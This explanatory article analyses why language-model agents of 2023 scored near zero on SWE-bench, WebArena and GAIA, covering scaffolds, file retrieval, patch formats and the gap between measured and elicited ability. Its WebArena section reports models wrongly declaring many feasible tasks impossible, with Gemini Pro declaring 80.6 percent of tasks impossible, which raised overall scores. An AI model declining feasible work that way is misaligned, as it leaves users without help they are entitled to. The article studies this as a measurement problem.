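# Near-zero scores of language-model agents on the first task suites of 2023

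## Agents, task suites and the first scores

A language-model agent is a computer program in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, works through a task by repeatedly choosing an action and receiving the result. In 2023 several research groups published the first realistic tests of agents. The tasks were ones people do at a computer, such as fixing a bug in a large piece of software, posting to a forum on a website, or looking up a fact that takes several searches to find. The best systems of the time fixed about 2 percent of the bugs, completed 14 percent of the website tasks and answered 15 percent of the look-up questions. People scored 78 percent on the website tasks and 92 percent on the look-up questions.

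Each of these scores depends on the model and its training, the text the model received, the actions it could take, and the rule for counting a task as done.

### From language model to agent

A language model takes in text and produces text. In the main stage of training, it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large collection of documents. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes this stage for GPT-4, the company's leading model that year, and a shorter second stage called reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's answers and further training makes the kind they prefer more likely. The second stage mostly affects how the model responds, and GPT-4 did about equally well on multiple-choice exam questions with and without it. OpenAI noted at the launch, however, that the model from the first stage needs careful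 prompting to respond to a question with an answer.

On its own, a model answers one prompt and stops, with no memory of earlier calls. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from a company that hosts open models, starts from this point. A model can write out a request to open a web page, but other software has to open it. That software is the scaffold. It supplies the model's prompts, tools and memory, and it carries out the actions. (Some engineers reserve "scaffold" for the instructions and tool descriptions and call the part that runs the loop a "harness"; many use the two words interchangeably.)

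Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *WebArena*, built working imitations of ordinary websites, including an online shop, on which to test agents. Suppose the task is to buy a certain product. One turn of the loop then goes like this:

1. The scaffold writes a prompt containing the task, the permitted actions, the previous action and the current page. The page appears as an accessibility tree, a text outline of its links, buttons and fields. One line reads "[1582] Add to Cart".
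2. The model writes a reply that includes an action: click [1582].
3. The scaffold finds the action in the reply and clicks the button.
4. The page changes. The scaffold turns the new page into text, puts it into a fresh prompt and calls the model again.

The loop ends when the model outputs an instruction to stop, with an answer if the task requires one, or when the scaffold reaches its step limit.

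In the notation of Zhou and colleagues, the agent picks action *a*ₜ based on the instruction *i*, the current observation *o*ₜ, and all earlier actions and observations. The website then moves from state *s*ₜ to state *s*ₜ₊₁ by fixed rules, and at the end a reward function checks the actions and the states along the way against the instruction. The process doesn't undo mistakes, so an agent that puts the wrong chair in the cart next observes a page with that chair in the cart, and has to correct the mistake itself.

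Because the scaffold affects performance so much, a test score measures the model and the scaffold together, as Anthropic explains in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. A scaffold can evidently make a model perform worse. In *GAIA*, Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on questions for AI assistants. On the medium-difficulty questions, it answered 2.6 percent correctly by itself, 9.7 percent with add-on tools that the researchers picked by hand, and 0.4 percent inside AutoGPT, a scaffold that selected tools automatically.

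### The models of 2023

Most of the early results come from three models: OpenAI's GPT-4 and the cheaper GPT-3.5, and Anthropic's Claude 2. A model's context window is the maximum amount of text it can take in at once, counted in tokens. The OpenAI models had small windows by later standards. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 with a window of 8,192 tokens, and OpenAI gave limited access to a version with 32,768, or about 50 pages. GPT-3.5 had a standard window of about 4,000 tokens until June, when a 16,000-token version appeared. According to Anthropic's *Claude 2* (2023), Claude 2 accepted prompts of 100,000 tokens from its release on July 11.

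Agents fill a model's context window quickly because every page or file they open has to go into a prompt. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is a suite of bug fixes and feature requests from real software projects, which average 438,000 lines of code. No context window in 2023 came close to holding that much, so a person or another program had to choose what the model would read.

The models also worked almost entirely from text. GPT-4 could accept images, but at launch OpenAI was preparing that feature with a single partner, and developers could send only text. Developers got image input on November 6, 2023, when OpenAI released a preview of GPT-4 Turbo at its first developer conference, which Crouse (2023) reported on in *OpenAI DevDay*. The new model had a 128,000-token window and a variant that accepted images. WebArena had come out that July, and although its websites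 could supply screenshots, its first agents worked from the text outline.

Tool calling has a similar chronology. A developer could always describe some actions in a prompt and search the reply for a command, as the WebArena scaffold does. On June 13, 2023, OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) announced versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 that OpenAI had fine-tuned (trained further on a narrower kind of example) to recognize when a call was due and to format it properly. The developer lists the available functions. If a user asks about the weather in Boston, the model replies with a structured request to run a weather function with "Boston" filled in, and the developer's code runs it.

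That is far from practice at finishing a task over dozens of calls. OpenAI did not announce any such training, but it did not rule it out either, since it withheld the details of how it trained GPT-4. Claude got tool use later, on November 21, when Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 2.1* (2023) presented it as a beta feature in early development. Willison (2023), a programmer who logs AI releases, noted that only a very limited set of partners could try it. The SWE-bench results for Claude 2 date from October, before Anthropic had offered tool use at all.

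### Why researchers wanted new tests

By the spring of 2023, the best models scored about as well as skilled people on the standard tests. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from school level to professional exams, GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent and GPT-3.5 scored 70.0 percent. Mialon and colleagues compared GPT-4's score with an estimated 89.8 percent for human experts and 34.5 percent for non-specialists. They judged the test close to solved, possibly in part because the training data contained test questions, a problem known as contamination. GPT-4 also placed around the top tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam, where GPT-3.5 had placed around the bottom tenth.

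In programming, the usual test was HumanEval, which asks for short Python functions and runs them to see whether they work. GPT-3.5 scored 48.1 percent, GPT-4 67.0 percent and Claude 2 71.2 percent. Scores were rising fast, though they could still improve. Jimenez and colleagues objected mainly that most of the problems are self-contained and need only a few lines of code. A working programmer first has to find the right lines among thousands of files.

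GPT-4 also did poorly on some tasks that did not require it to act as an agent. The OpenAI report that contains its bar exam result also shows that it solved 3 of 45 hard problems from LeetCode, a site for practicing coding interviews, and had a rating below the fifth percentile on Codeforces, a programming contest site. These problems need no browsing and no large codebase, so a low score on a realistic coding suite should have been less surprising than the headline exam results suggested.

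Zhou and colleagues objected that many earlier web tests used toy sites or stored copies of pages, and that some graded an agent by comparing its actions with a reference sequence, which penalizes an agent that reaches the goal by another route. They checked the outcome instead. Mialon and colleagues objected to replacing every saturated exam with a harder one. They wanted questions that an ordinary person finds easy but tedious. One of their simplest questions asks how many people enrolled in a particular clinical trial on acne, as listed on a US government health website. The answer is 90, and one person took eight steps and eight minutes to find it.

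### The first scores

The table gives the headline result for each suite. The month is that of the suite's first publication.

| Suite | Month | Tasks | Best system | Its score | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (tasks on websites) | July 2023 | 812 | GPT-4 as an agent, reading pages as text | 14.41% | 78.24% |
| SWE-bench (bug fixes and feature requests in code) | October 2023 | 2,294 | Claude 2, writing each answer in a single pass | 1.96% | not measured |
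| GAIA (questions that need tools) | November 2023 | 466 | GPT-4 with plugins chosen by hand | 15% | 92% |

Claude 2 resolved 1.96 percent of the 2,294 tasks, or about 45. Under the same conditions, GPT-4 Turbo resolved 1.31 percent (about 30 tasks) and GPT-3.5 resolved 0.17 percent (four tasks). A later version of the paper adds Claude 3 Opus, a model from 2024, which resolved 3.79 percent.

Strictly speaking, none of the SWE-bench figures is an agent's score, although people often quote them alongside agents' scores. The model received the problem and some files picked by a keyword search, then wrote its changes in one pass, without running the code or opening another file. Jimenez and colleagues described these runs as the simplest and most straightforward baselines, and encouraged others to try agents.

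"Near zero" accurately describes the scores on SWE-bench, but only loosely describes those on WebArena and GAIA. The 14.41 percent score on WebArena represents 117 completed tasks. The GAIA average combines scores that fall from 30.3 percent on the easiest questions to zero on the 75 hardest.

In the human column, the WebArena figure comes from five computer science graduate students who worked on 170 of the tasks, and the GAIA figure comes from the paid annotators who checked that the questions had clear answers. SWE-bench has no human figure because no people took part. Each of its tasks comes from a change that a project's maintainers accepted, so somebody solved it once, but this doesn't show how often a programmer new to the project would succeed or how many hours they would need.

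### Score, elicited ability and trained ability

GPT-4's score of 14 percent does not by itself show that it could do 14 percent of such tasks, or that a model like it is that far from being useful. These claims are easy to confuse, but each needs different evidence.

The score describes one run of a particular model with a particular scaffold, set of prompts and grader. It is the only one of the three that anyone observes directly.

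Elicited ability is what a model can do when someone makes a serious effort to get the best out of it, with clearer prompts, better tools or repeated attempts, but without changing its weights (the numbers set during training). Small changes can matter. GPT-4 first scored 11.70 percent on WebArena, and its score rose to the published 14.41 percent after the researchers deleted one instruction, which told the agent to stop if it believed a task was impossible. The published figure therefore already reflects a little elicitation, and other changes might have raised it further.

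Trained ability is what the model could do after further training on work of this kind, which changes its weights. SWE-bench includes a small example. CodeLlama, an open model for writing code, could not follow detailed instructions for editing a whole project and tended to produce placeholders or unrelated code. Jimenez and colleagues trained it further on about 10,000 real problems and their fixes. The larger of the two new models resolved 0.70 percent of the tasks, which was still very low but four times the rate of GPT-3.5.

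The relation between the three can be put in one line. Write *S*(*m*, *s*) for the success rate of model *m* in scaffold *s*, and *s*₀ for the scaffold in the original test. Then

*S*(*m*, *s*₀) ≤ max over *s* of *S*(*m*, *s*) ≤ max over *m′* and *s* of *S*(*m′*, *s*)

where *m′* ranges over the models that further training could make out of *m*, including *m* itself. Leaving aside luck and faulty grading, a first score is a lower bound on elicited ability, and elicited ability is a lower bound on trained ability. The line does not give the size of the gaps, which could be small or very large. Nor can any experiment find the true maximum: a better scaffold raises the lower bound, and a failed attempt to build one proves little.

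Both maxima also need limits to be meaningful. A scaffold that gives the model part of the solution doesn't count as elicitation. Claude 2's score on SWE-bench rose from 1.96 to 4.8 percent when the researchers gave it exactly the files that the real fix had changed, information that an engineer starting on the problem may not have. That result helps to show where the difficulty lies, but Claude 2 could not have reached that score in use. Enough training turns any model into a different one, so a claim about trained ability has to specify roughly how much data and computation it allows.

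In January 2026 Anthropic reported that models' scores on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of the original tasks that people had checked, had risen from 40 percent to over 80 percent in a year. New models, new scaffolds and new training all contributed, so the rise does not show how much of the improvement GPT-4 or Claude 2 could already have achieved. Measuring that requires experiments that hold the model fixed and change one thing at a time.

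## How the bug-fixing score of two percent came about

In the SWE-bench paper, Jimenez and colleagues gave Claude 2 the same tasks under several conditions, for instance with and without help in finding the code to edit. Comparing the results gives a rough idea of how much the automatic search, the answer format and the model's own programming each contributed to the score of 1.96 percent.

### One task from start to finish

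Many open-source projects keep their code on GitHub, a website that stores each project's files and their history in a repository. Users report bugs and request features in posts called issues. A programmer with a solution submits a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes to the code, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it. Each SWE-bench task pairs an issue with the pull request that resolved it.

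One of the tasks comes from Sphinx, a program that generates documentation for Python code. A user had reported that Sphinx formatted lists headed "Other Parameters" wrongly when a particular setting was on, and had pasted in the code that seemed to be at fault. The Sphinx repository holds roughly 1,500 files and 420,000 lines of code. In a standard run, a task like this goes as follows:

1. A search program ranks the repository's files by how well their words match the issue, using a keyword method called BM25. It takes files from the top of the ranking until they fill a set limit, such as 13,000 tokens.
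2. A script builds a prompt from the issue, these files, an example of a patch, and an instruction to reply with a single patch. A patch is a text file that lists which lines to remove, which to add, and where.
3. The model writes its patch in one pass.
4. A script applies the patch to a copy of the repository as it stood before the real fix. If the patch does not fit, the script tries to repair its formatting and applies it again.
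5. The script runs the project's tests, including the ones that came with the real fix, which the model has not seen. In the median task, one test checks the fix and 51 others check that existing features still work. The task counts as resolved only if all of them pass.

Because Claude 2 was not run as an agent, it could not retrieve a faulty file that the search program had missed, and it received no feedback on mistakes in its patch. It also had only one attempt per task, because answers were expensive to generate. On the SWE-bench website, the researchers call this method retrieval-augmented generation, the general term for putting search results into a model's prompt.

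Longer deliberation does not make up for missing code. In *Can Github issues be solved with Tree Of Thoughts?*, La Rosa, Hulse and Liu (2024) gave four open models the issue, the repository's name and a version identifier, but none of the files. Each model drafted five plans, voted for the best one, wrote five patches from it and scored them. Each model attempted 100 to 150 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a subset of simpler tasks, and none resolved any. These models were fairly weak, but GPT-4 without retrieved files also scored zero on Lite, according to the leaderboard the paper reproduces.

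### From 93,139 pull requests to 2,294 tasks

Jimenez and colleagues chose 12 popular repositories from the most downloaded Python packages of August 2023 and collected all 93,139 of their pull requests. They first kept the 11,407 that the maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue, and that changed the project's test files.

For the second filter, a script installed each candidate's project as it stood at the time, added the new tests, and ran them before and after applying the real fix. The researchers dropped a candidate if the installation failed or if no test went from failing to passing. They also dropped candidates whose tests called a function or class that the real fix had introduced, since nobody could guess its name from the issue. The final 2,294 tasks are about 2.5 percent of the original pull requests.

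This process favors well-kept projects whose contributors write tests, and one of them, the web framework Django, supplies 850 of the tasks. It does not favor very large changes. The median fix changes about 15 lines in a single function, though a few huge fixes raise the average to 33 lines in 1.7 files. The filters guarantee that the tests distinguish repaired code from faulty code, but not that the issue gives enough information to pass them. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) later identified some tasks as hard or impossible to solve, so the scores somewhat understate the models' ability.

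Because the code is public, a model might also have seen the real fix in its training data. Jimenez and colleagues checked for this by comparing results on tasks from before 2023 with results on later ones. When given the right files, Claude 2 resolved 4.87 percent of the earlier tasks and 4.23 percent of the later ones, so memorized fixes probably contributed little.

### What the search for files cost

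BM25, a method from search engines, scores a file by the words it shares with the query, giving rare words more weight and correcting for the file's length. The researchers put each file's path at the top of its text so that a file name in the issue would count as a match. But a bug report often describes a symptom in the user's own words, and the faulty code may share few of them.

The researchers ran each model with several limits on the amount of retrieved text and reported its best result. Claude 2 did best with the smallest limit, 13,000 tokens. At that limit, in 26 percent of tasks the search found every file that the real fix had edited, and in 65 percent it found none of them, so Claude 2 was usually trying to repair code it could not see. At 27,000 tokens, the search still missed every needed file in almost half the tasks.

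Jimenez and colleagues showed how much this mattered by giving Claude 2 exactly the files that the real fix had edited, a setup they call the oracle setting. In another variant, they cut these files down to the lines the fix had changed, plus 15 lines on either side.

| What Claude 2 received | Patches that applied | Tasks resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Files chosen by BM25, up to 13,000 tokens | 43% | 1.96% |
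| The files that the real fix edited | about 63% | 4.80% |
| Only the code near the real edits | 68% | 5.93% |

Supplying the right files multiplied the score by almost two and a half. A rough calculation suggests that poor retrieval can explain the whole difference. Suppose Claude 2 could resolve a task only when BM25 had found all the needed files, and then succeeded as often as in the oracle setting. Its expected score would be 26 percent of 4.8 percent, or about 1.25 percent. Its actual score was higher, perhaps because the search works best on issues that name the faulty file or function, which are also easier to resolve.

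In absolute terms, however, the search accounts for only a small part of the failures. With the right files in the prompt, Claude 2 still failed on 95 percent of the tasks. This oracle setting supplies only the files that the fix changes, and a programmer may also need to read others, such as modules that call the edited function. But missing files cannot explain why the model failed on so many fixes of about 15 lines.

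### Why more text lowered the score

The search missed many of the needed files. Scores fell when the prompt included more of the search results, even though those results contained more of the needed files and Claude 2's context window had plenty of room for them.

| Limit on retrieved text | Tasks with all needed files | Claude 2 | SWE-Llama 13b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 tokens | 26% | 1.96% | 0.70% |
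| 27,000 tokens | 40% | 1.87% | 0.48% |
| 50,000 tokens | 46% | 1.22% | 0.00% |

SWE-Llama 13b is the larger of the two models the researchers trained. For Claude 2, the percentages correspond to about 45, 43 and 28 tasks. The difference between 45 and 43 is small enough to be chance, but the fall to 28 probably isn't, particularly as SWE-Llama's score fell too.

Jimenez and colleagues attribute the decline to distraction. Most of the added text has nothing to do with the bug, and the models often failed to locate the lines that needed to change. In the oracle setting, Claude 2's success rate also dropped sharply as prompts got longer. This is weaker evidence, because a longer prompt may mean that the fix touches large or numerous files, which would make the task harder anyway. Cutting the files down to the code near the edit avoids this problem because it shortens the prompt for the same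 tasks. Doing so raised the score from 4.80 to 5.93 percent, but it also showed the model where to make the change, so the gain reflects both the shorter prompt and a strong hint.

Later models had the same weakness. *LongCodeBench* (Rando, Kyuragi and colleagues, 2025) used nearly the same prompt on newer bug-fixing tasks. Each prompt included the files that the real fix had edited, and random files from the repository filled the remaining space, so a failed search could not explain a low score. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet resolved 29 percent of the tasks with prompts of 32,000 tokens, 15 percent at 128,000 and 3 percent at 256,000. Each length had its own set of 100 tasks, so differences in difficulty may have affected the trend. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed at 22 to 25 percent up to 256,000 tokens, then fell to 7 percent at a million. Models evidently differ a good deal in their sensitivity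 to surplus text, and a suite that fills the prompt with search results tests this sensitivity along with programming skill.

### Errors of format

A model that has found the right lines still has to write a valid patch. Each block of changes begins with a header that gives the passage's starting line and its length in lines before and after the change. The passage follows, with a minus sign before each line to remove, a plus sign before each line to add, and some unchanged lines to mark the place. The unchanged lines have to match the file. A model writes its answer from beginning to end, so it has to state the line counts before it has written the lines.

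Only 43 percent of Claude 2's patches applied in the standard run, and about four in ten of those needed the automatic repair first. The researchers suggest that models see few patches in training compared with ordinary code files, so they tried asking for the complete edited file instead, which should have been more familiar.

In the oracle setting, Claude 2 resolved 2.2 percent of tasks when it rewrote whole files, against 4.8 percent when it wrote patches. File length does not seem to fully explain the gap, because on the shorter half of the tasks the scores were 3.9 and 7.8 percent, still a factor of two. Jimenez and colleagues did not isolate the cause. One likely reason is that a patch changes only part of a file, while a model that rewrites the whole file has to copy everything that should stay the same, and any copying error can break a feature that worked before.

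The resolve rate is the share of patches that apply, multiplied by the share of those that pass the tests. For the standard run this is

0.43 × 0.046 ≈ 0.0196

If all of Claude 2's patches had applied, and had passed the tests at the same rate as the ones that did apply, its score would have been 4.6 percent. The same calculation gives about 8 percent in the oracle setting and 9 percent when the model saw only the code near the edit. These figures are probably too high, because the patches that failed to apply tended to be longer and may have belonged to harder tasks. Formatting errors perhaps halved Claude 2's score, and failed searches had a similar effect, but without either problem it would still have scored below 10 percent.

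### Errors in the code

Most of the remaining failures were patches that applied but did not fix the problem. The paper's appendix sorts 1,078 of Claude 2's patches from the oracle setting by their test results.

| Result | Patches |
|---|---|
| Passed all the tests for the fix and broke nothing (resolved) | 110 |
| Passed all the tests for the fix but broke something else | 26 |
| Passed some of the tests for the fix | 35 |
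| Passed none of the tests for the fix and broke nothing | 471 |
| Passed none of the tests for the fix and broke something | 436 |

Strict grading is not the main reason for the low score, because few patches were near misses. If the researchers had also accepted the 61 patches in the second and third rows, Claude 2's score in this setting would have risen only from 4.8 to 7.5 percent.

The researchers examined an attempt by SWE-Llama 13b at the Sphinx task in the oracle setting. The model found the right function in a prompt of 1,558 lines, at line 684 of the function's file. Its patch applied, but it rewrote the function as though the relevant Sphinx option were always on. The real fix checks the option first, as a neighboring function in the same file already did. One of the tests produces documentation with the option off, and it failed.

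Claude 2 made a similar mistake on a task from Astropy, a package for astronomers. A user had complained that Astropy accepted certain commands in data files, such as "READ SERR", only in capital letters. Claude 2 found the pattern that recognized these commands and changed it from capitals to lower case, so Astropy then rejected the capitals. The patch failed the new test and several old ones. The real fix made the pattern ignore case.

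In both examples the model found the right place in the code, but its change suited the case in the issue and not the other cases the code had to handle. Jimenez and colleagues saw the same tendency in other patches they read. The models' patches were also much smaller than the real fixes. Claude 2's patches that applied rarely changed more than one file and added 4 lines on average, while the real fixes for the same tasks added 12.

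These are programming errors, but the test conditions made them harder to correct. The old tests that failed on the Astropy patch were part of the project. A programmer who ran them would have seen that the change had broken something and could have tried again. The same applies to most of the 436 patches in the last row of the table, and the researchers suggested that letting models run the existing tests could help. It would have helped less directly with the 471 patches that neither broke nor fixed anything, because the model would have needed to write its own test to reproduce the bug.

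About 2 percent of the issues contain images, typically a faulty chart from a plotting package. These tasks required the ability to view images, which none of the models had. The models received only a link to the image.

### GPT-4's score of zero

In the first published results, GPT-4 did worse than Claude 2. To save money, Jimenez and colleagues ran it on a random quarter of the suite, 574 tasks, and it resolved none when given files retrieved by BM25. At Claude 2's rate it would have resolved about 11, so bad luck is not a plausible explanation. The subset does not seem unusual either. *MAGIS* (2024), which tested a GPT-4-based system on the same 574 tasks, cites evidence that results on the subset match those on the full suite.

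GPT-4's score of zero mostly reflects trouble with the answer format. Fewer than 15 percent of its patches applied, compared with 26 percent for GPT-3.5, an older and generally weaker model. In the oracle setting, about two thirds of the GPT-4 patches that applied had needed the automatic repair, compared with a quarter for Claude 2. GPT-4 was also limited by its 32,000-token window, which was too small for the complete oracle prompt in about 16 percent of tasks.

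GPT-4 resolved 10 of the 574 tasks, or 1.7 percent, when given the right files. (The main text of the paper gives 1.3 percent, which does not match the count in the appendix.) It scored 3.4 percent when given only the code near the edit. A score of zero from a model that could plainly write code reflects the patch format more than the model's ability to fix bugs.

### What fine-tuning on patches taught

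Jimenez and colleagues trained SWE-Llama on roughly 10,000 issues and fixes from 37 Python repositories that were not in the test. They gave the model each issue and the files that the real fix had edited, and trained it to produce the real patch. Training the larger model took 47 hours on eight graphics processors, which is very little by commercial standards.

In the oracle setting, SWE-Llama 13b resolved 91 tasks, or 4.0 percent, close to Claude 2's 110. With files retrieved by BM25, its score fell by a factor of almost six, to 0.70 percent, while Claude 2's fell by a factor of 2.4.

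The training data explains much of this. In every training example, the correct patch edited every file in the prompt, so the model never had to ignore a file, but BM25 returns many files that should not be changed. In the BM25 run, 54 percent of SWE-Llama's patches applied, more than for Claude 2, so formatting was not the problem. After a modest amount of training, this fairly small open model could write valid patches and fix bugs about as often as Claude 2 when it was given the right files, an ability that the 0.70 percent score does not reflect.

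The two models also succeeded on different tasks. In the oracle setting, Claude 2 resolved only 42 percent of the tasks that SWE-Llama 13b resolved. Together they resolved about 163 tasks, or 7 percent of the suite. This suggests that the models of 2023 could resolve more tasks than any single run shows, and that a second attempt would have raised the scores if the system had a way to recognize a correct patch.

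### A stronger model with the same method

With BM25 and a single pass, even Claude 3 Opus, one of the strongest models of early 2024, resolved only 3.79 percent of the tasks, nearly twice Claude 2's score. In *SWE-agent*, the same model resolved 10.5 percent when it could look through the repository and run commands.

The model could therefore fix many bugs that it had no chance of fixing with the original method. When BM25 misses the needed files, as it does in most tasks at the 13,000-token limit, better programming ability helps little. The ratio between the two scores can't be assumed to hold for Claude 2, though, because an agent has to choose sensible actions and recover from errors, and a weaker model may get less out of the same tools.

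The 3.79 percent also does not show that a model needs tools to do well on this suite. In *Putting It All into Context*, Jiang, Ruan and colleagues (2025) used neither tools nor a scaffold, and put the entire environment into the prompt of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model with a very large context window. It resolved 38 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, against 32 percent for comparable systems with carefully tuned agent scaffolds. Verified excludes many of the full suite's faulty tasks, which raises the score, but hardly tenfold. In the tests by Rando and colleagues, where the prompt was close to the original and random files surrounded the right ones, the same Gemini model resolved between 1 and 6 percent. The two sets of tasks differ, but a gap this large suggests that the choice of prompt matters a great deal even when the model cannot act. Nobody could have tried Jiang and colleagues'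 approach with Claude 2 in 2023, because its context window was too small.

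## How the website-task score of fourteen percent came about

Unlike the bug-fixing scores, GPT-4's score of 14.41 percent on WebArena comes from an actual agent and was not affected by poor file retrieval or a difficult patch format. But the scaffold still withheld a lot from the model, and one sentence in the prompt changed the score by almost three points.

### Four websites and 812 tasks

Zhou and colleagues sorted about 200 stretches of browsing from their own browser histories by purpose. They picked four prominent kinds of website and built one of each from open-source software: an online shop, a discussion forum like Reddit, a copy of GitLab (a site where programmers store and share code), and the back office where a shop's staff manage products and orders. They filled the sites with data from real ones. The shop lists about 90,000 products, and the forum holds 127,390 posts. The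 agent can also use a map of the northeastern United States, a calculator, a notepad and an offline copy of Wikipedia.

The sites run on the researchers' own machines. Live websites change from week to week and often block automated visitors, which would make it hard to compare two agents fairly. A private copy also lets the researchers undo whatever an agent has ordered or deleted. The agent is already logged in as a user with a history, such as more than 35 orders in the shop over two years.

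The researchers wrote 241 templates with blanks to fill in, such as "create a {{site1}} account identical to my {{site2}} one", and produced 812 tasks from them. They excluded tasks that take only one or two actions, and they encouraged unusual constraints because common tasks were too easy to think of. The suite is therefore probably somewhat harder than a random sample of what people do on such sites.

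### Grading by answer and by outcome

When a task asks for information, a script compares the agent's answer with a reference answer. Some answers must match exactly, such as the name of the customer with the most canceled orders. Others only have to contain certain items, such as a customer's name and email address. When the wording can vary, as with "2h58min" and "2 hours 58 minutes", GPT-4 judges whether the two answers are equivalent. The researchers checked 40 of these judgments by hand and agreed with 39.

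When a task changes something on a site, a short program inspects the result. One task is to ask on the forum whether the user needs a car in New York. The program checks that the latest post is in the New York section and that its text contains "a car in NYC".

These rules produce some scoring errors. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) points out that exact matching can reject a correct answer that is worded differently. *WebArena Verified*, an audit of all 812 tasks, reduced wrongful rejections by about 11 percent for the agent it tested.

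### What the model saw at each step

Each prompt contains general instructions, two worked examples, the task, the permitted actions, the current page's address and accessibility tree, a list of open tabs and the previous action. The model reasons in writing before it gives a command. The number in a command such as click [1582] identifies a line in the accessibility tree, so the model does not have to work out where a button is on the screen.

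In one successful run, GPT-4 had to report the status of the user's latest order and when it would arrive:

1. On the shop's home page, GPT-4 reasoned that it needed the account page and clicked [1256], the link to it.
2. On the account page, it clicked [4165], the link to the user's orders.
3. It took the order at the top of the list to be the latest and clicked [6342] to view it.
4. The order's page gave the status as canceled. GPT-4 concluded that the order would not arrive, and stopped with that answer.

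This task suits the scaffold because each page contains everything the agent needs to choose its next action. The prompt leaves out earlier pages, the model's earlier reasoning, and every action before the last. WebArena's formal description allows an agent to base its choice on its whole history, but the agent the researchers tested received very little of it.

Other tasks depend much more on memory. In one, the agent has to find Pittsburgh's art museums on Wikipedia, look up each one on the map, plan a short driving route and save the order of visits in a file on GitLab. Once the agent leaves Wikipedia, the list of museums is no longer in its prompt. It could save the list in the notepad or return to the Wikipedia tab, but it would have to plan for this, whereas a person would remember some of the names.

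The scaffold also cut long pages to 1,920 tokens. *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities* (Akter, Yu and colleagues, 2023) kept this limit from the original experiments when it repeated the WebArena test with several models. GPT-4's context window had room for considerably more of each page. On a long page, the line the agent needs may fall outside the limit, and after the agent scrolls down to find it, the top of the page is no longer in its prompt.

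### Limits on a run

The scaffold allowed 30 actions per task. In tests by Akter and colleagues, most runs of GPT-4 Turbo took between 10 and 30 steps, so the limit was fairly generous for an agent that made steady progress. It was tighter for repetitive tasks, such as copying all of Facebook's repositories, and for an agent that needed many steps to recover from an early mistake.

The scaffold also ended a run if the agent repeated the same action more than three times on an unchanged page or gave three invalid commands in a row. The researchers considered both to be signs that a run was likely to fail. This rule may have prevented a few successes by ending runs in which the model would have corrected itself. But the model had some chance to recover, because the scaffold added an error message to the next prompt after a badly formatted command.

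The temperature setting controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At zero, the model always picks the most likely token. At 1.0, the value in these experiments, it picks tokens roughly in proportion to their probability. Zhou and colleagues chose the high value because their early agents often gave up too soon, and they hoped randomness would encourage exploration. But an unlucky choice at any step can send the agent to the wrong page.

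Temperature made almost no difference for GPT-3.5, which completed 6.28 percent of the tasks at temperature zero and 6.16 percent at 1.0, a difference of one task. GPT-4 might have responded differently, since it had more successful runs that a random error could have ruined, but the published results don't include the same comparison for GPT-4.

### One sentence about impossible tasks

Some WebArena tasks have no solution. One asks for the shop's contact number, which does not appear on the site. The correct response is "N/A", and the original prompt included an instruction to give this answer if the agent believed a task was impossible.

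GPT-4 wrongly declared 54.9 percent of the feasible tasks (428) impossible. This count comes from an earlier version of the paper, in which GPT-4 scored 10.59 percent overall. A later version reports scores of 11.70 percent with the prompt's sentence about impossible tasks and 14.41 percent without it.

The rise from 10.59 to 11.70 percent amounts to nine tasks and may not reflect better performance. Between the two versions, the researchers replaced GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 as the judge of free-form answers. They also relaxed at least one text check, which had originally required the forum post about the car to contain the longer phrase "whether I need a car in NYC". At temperature 1.0, chance could also account for several tasks.

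The effect of deleting the sentence becomes clearer when feasible and impossible tasks are counted separately. With the sentence, GPT-4 succeeded on 8.63 percent of the feasible tasks and 77.78 percent of the impossible ones. If *f* is the share of impossible tasks in the suite, then

77.78*f* + 8.63(1 − *f*) = 11.70

which gives *f* ≈ 0.044. GPT-4's results without the sentence (13.02 percent of feasible tasks, 44.44 percent of impossible ones and 14.41 percent overall) give the same value. That is 36 of the 812 tasks, and it allows the published percentages to be turned back into numbers of tasks.

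| Agent | Sentence in the prompt? | Feasible tasks completed (of 776) | Impossible tasks recognized (of 36) | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | yes | 67 | 28 | 11.70% |
| GPT-4 | no | 101 | 16 | 14.41% |
| GPT-3.5 | yes | 50 | 21 | 8.75% |
| GPT-3.5 | no | 47 | 3 | 6.16% |
| Always answers "N/A" | – | 0 | 36 | 4.43% |

Deleting the instruction raised the number of feasible tasks GPT-4 completed from 67 to 101, an increase unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-4 recognized 12 fewer impossible tasks, but it still recognized 16 because it sometimes explained, without being told to, why it could not do what the user had asked.

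GPT-3.5 did worse without the sentence because it recognized only 3 impossible tasks instead of 21, though it completed about as many feasible ones. The best prompt for one model was therefore not the best for the other, and comparing them under a single prompt would have been somewhat unfair to one of them. GPT-4 led by 3 percentage points with the sentence and by 8 without it.

### The score for always answering "N/A"

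An agent that answered "N/A" to every task without looking at a page would score about 4.4 percent, a high baseline for a suite on which the best agent scored 14 percent. TEXT-BISON-001, a Google model that Zhou and colleagues also tested, scored 5.05 percent, only five tasks more than an agent that always answered "N/A" would have completed.

A model can raise its overall score by declaring many tasks impossible, even if it completes fewer of the feasible ones. In tests by Akter and colleagues, Google's Gemini Pro declared 80.6 percent of all tasks impossible when the prompt included the sentence. Its overall score was 7.12 percent, up from 6.25 percent without the sentence, but its success rate on feasible tasks fell from 4.83 percent to 3.52 percent. More than half of the tasks it got right with the sentence were impossible ones.

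The success rate on feasible tasks is therefore a better measure of what an agent can do. For GPT-4 it was 13.0 percent, slightly below the headline figure. GPT-4 Turbo, which Akter and colleagues ran without the sentence, scored 14.2 percent on feasible tasks and 14.9 percent overall, so a newer version of the model produced a similar result.

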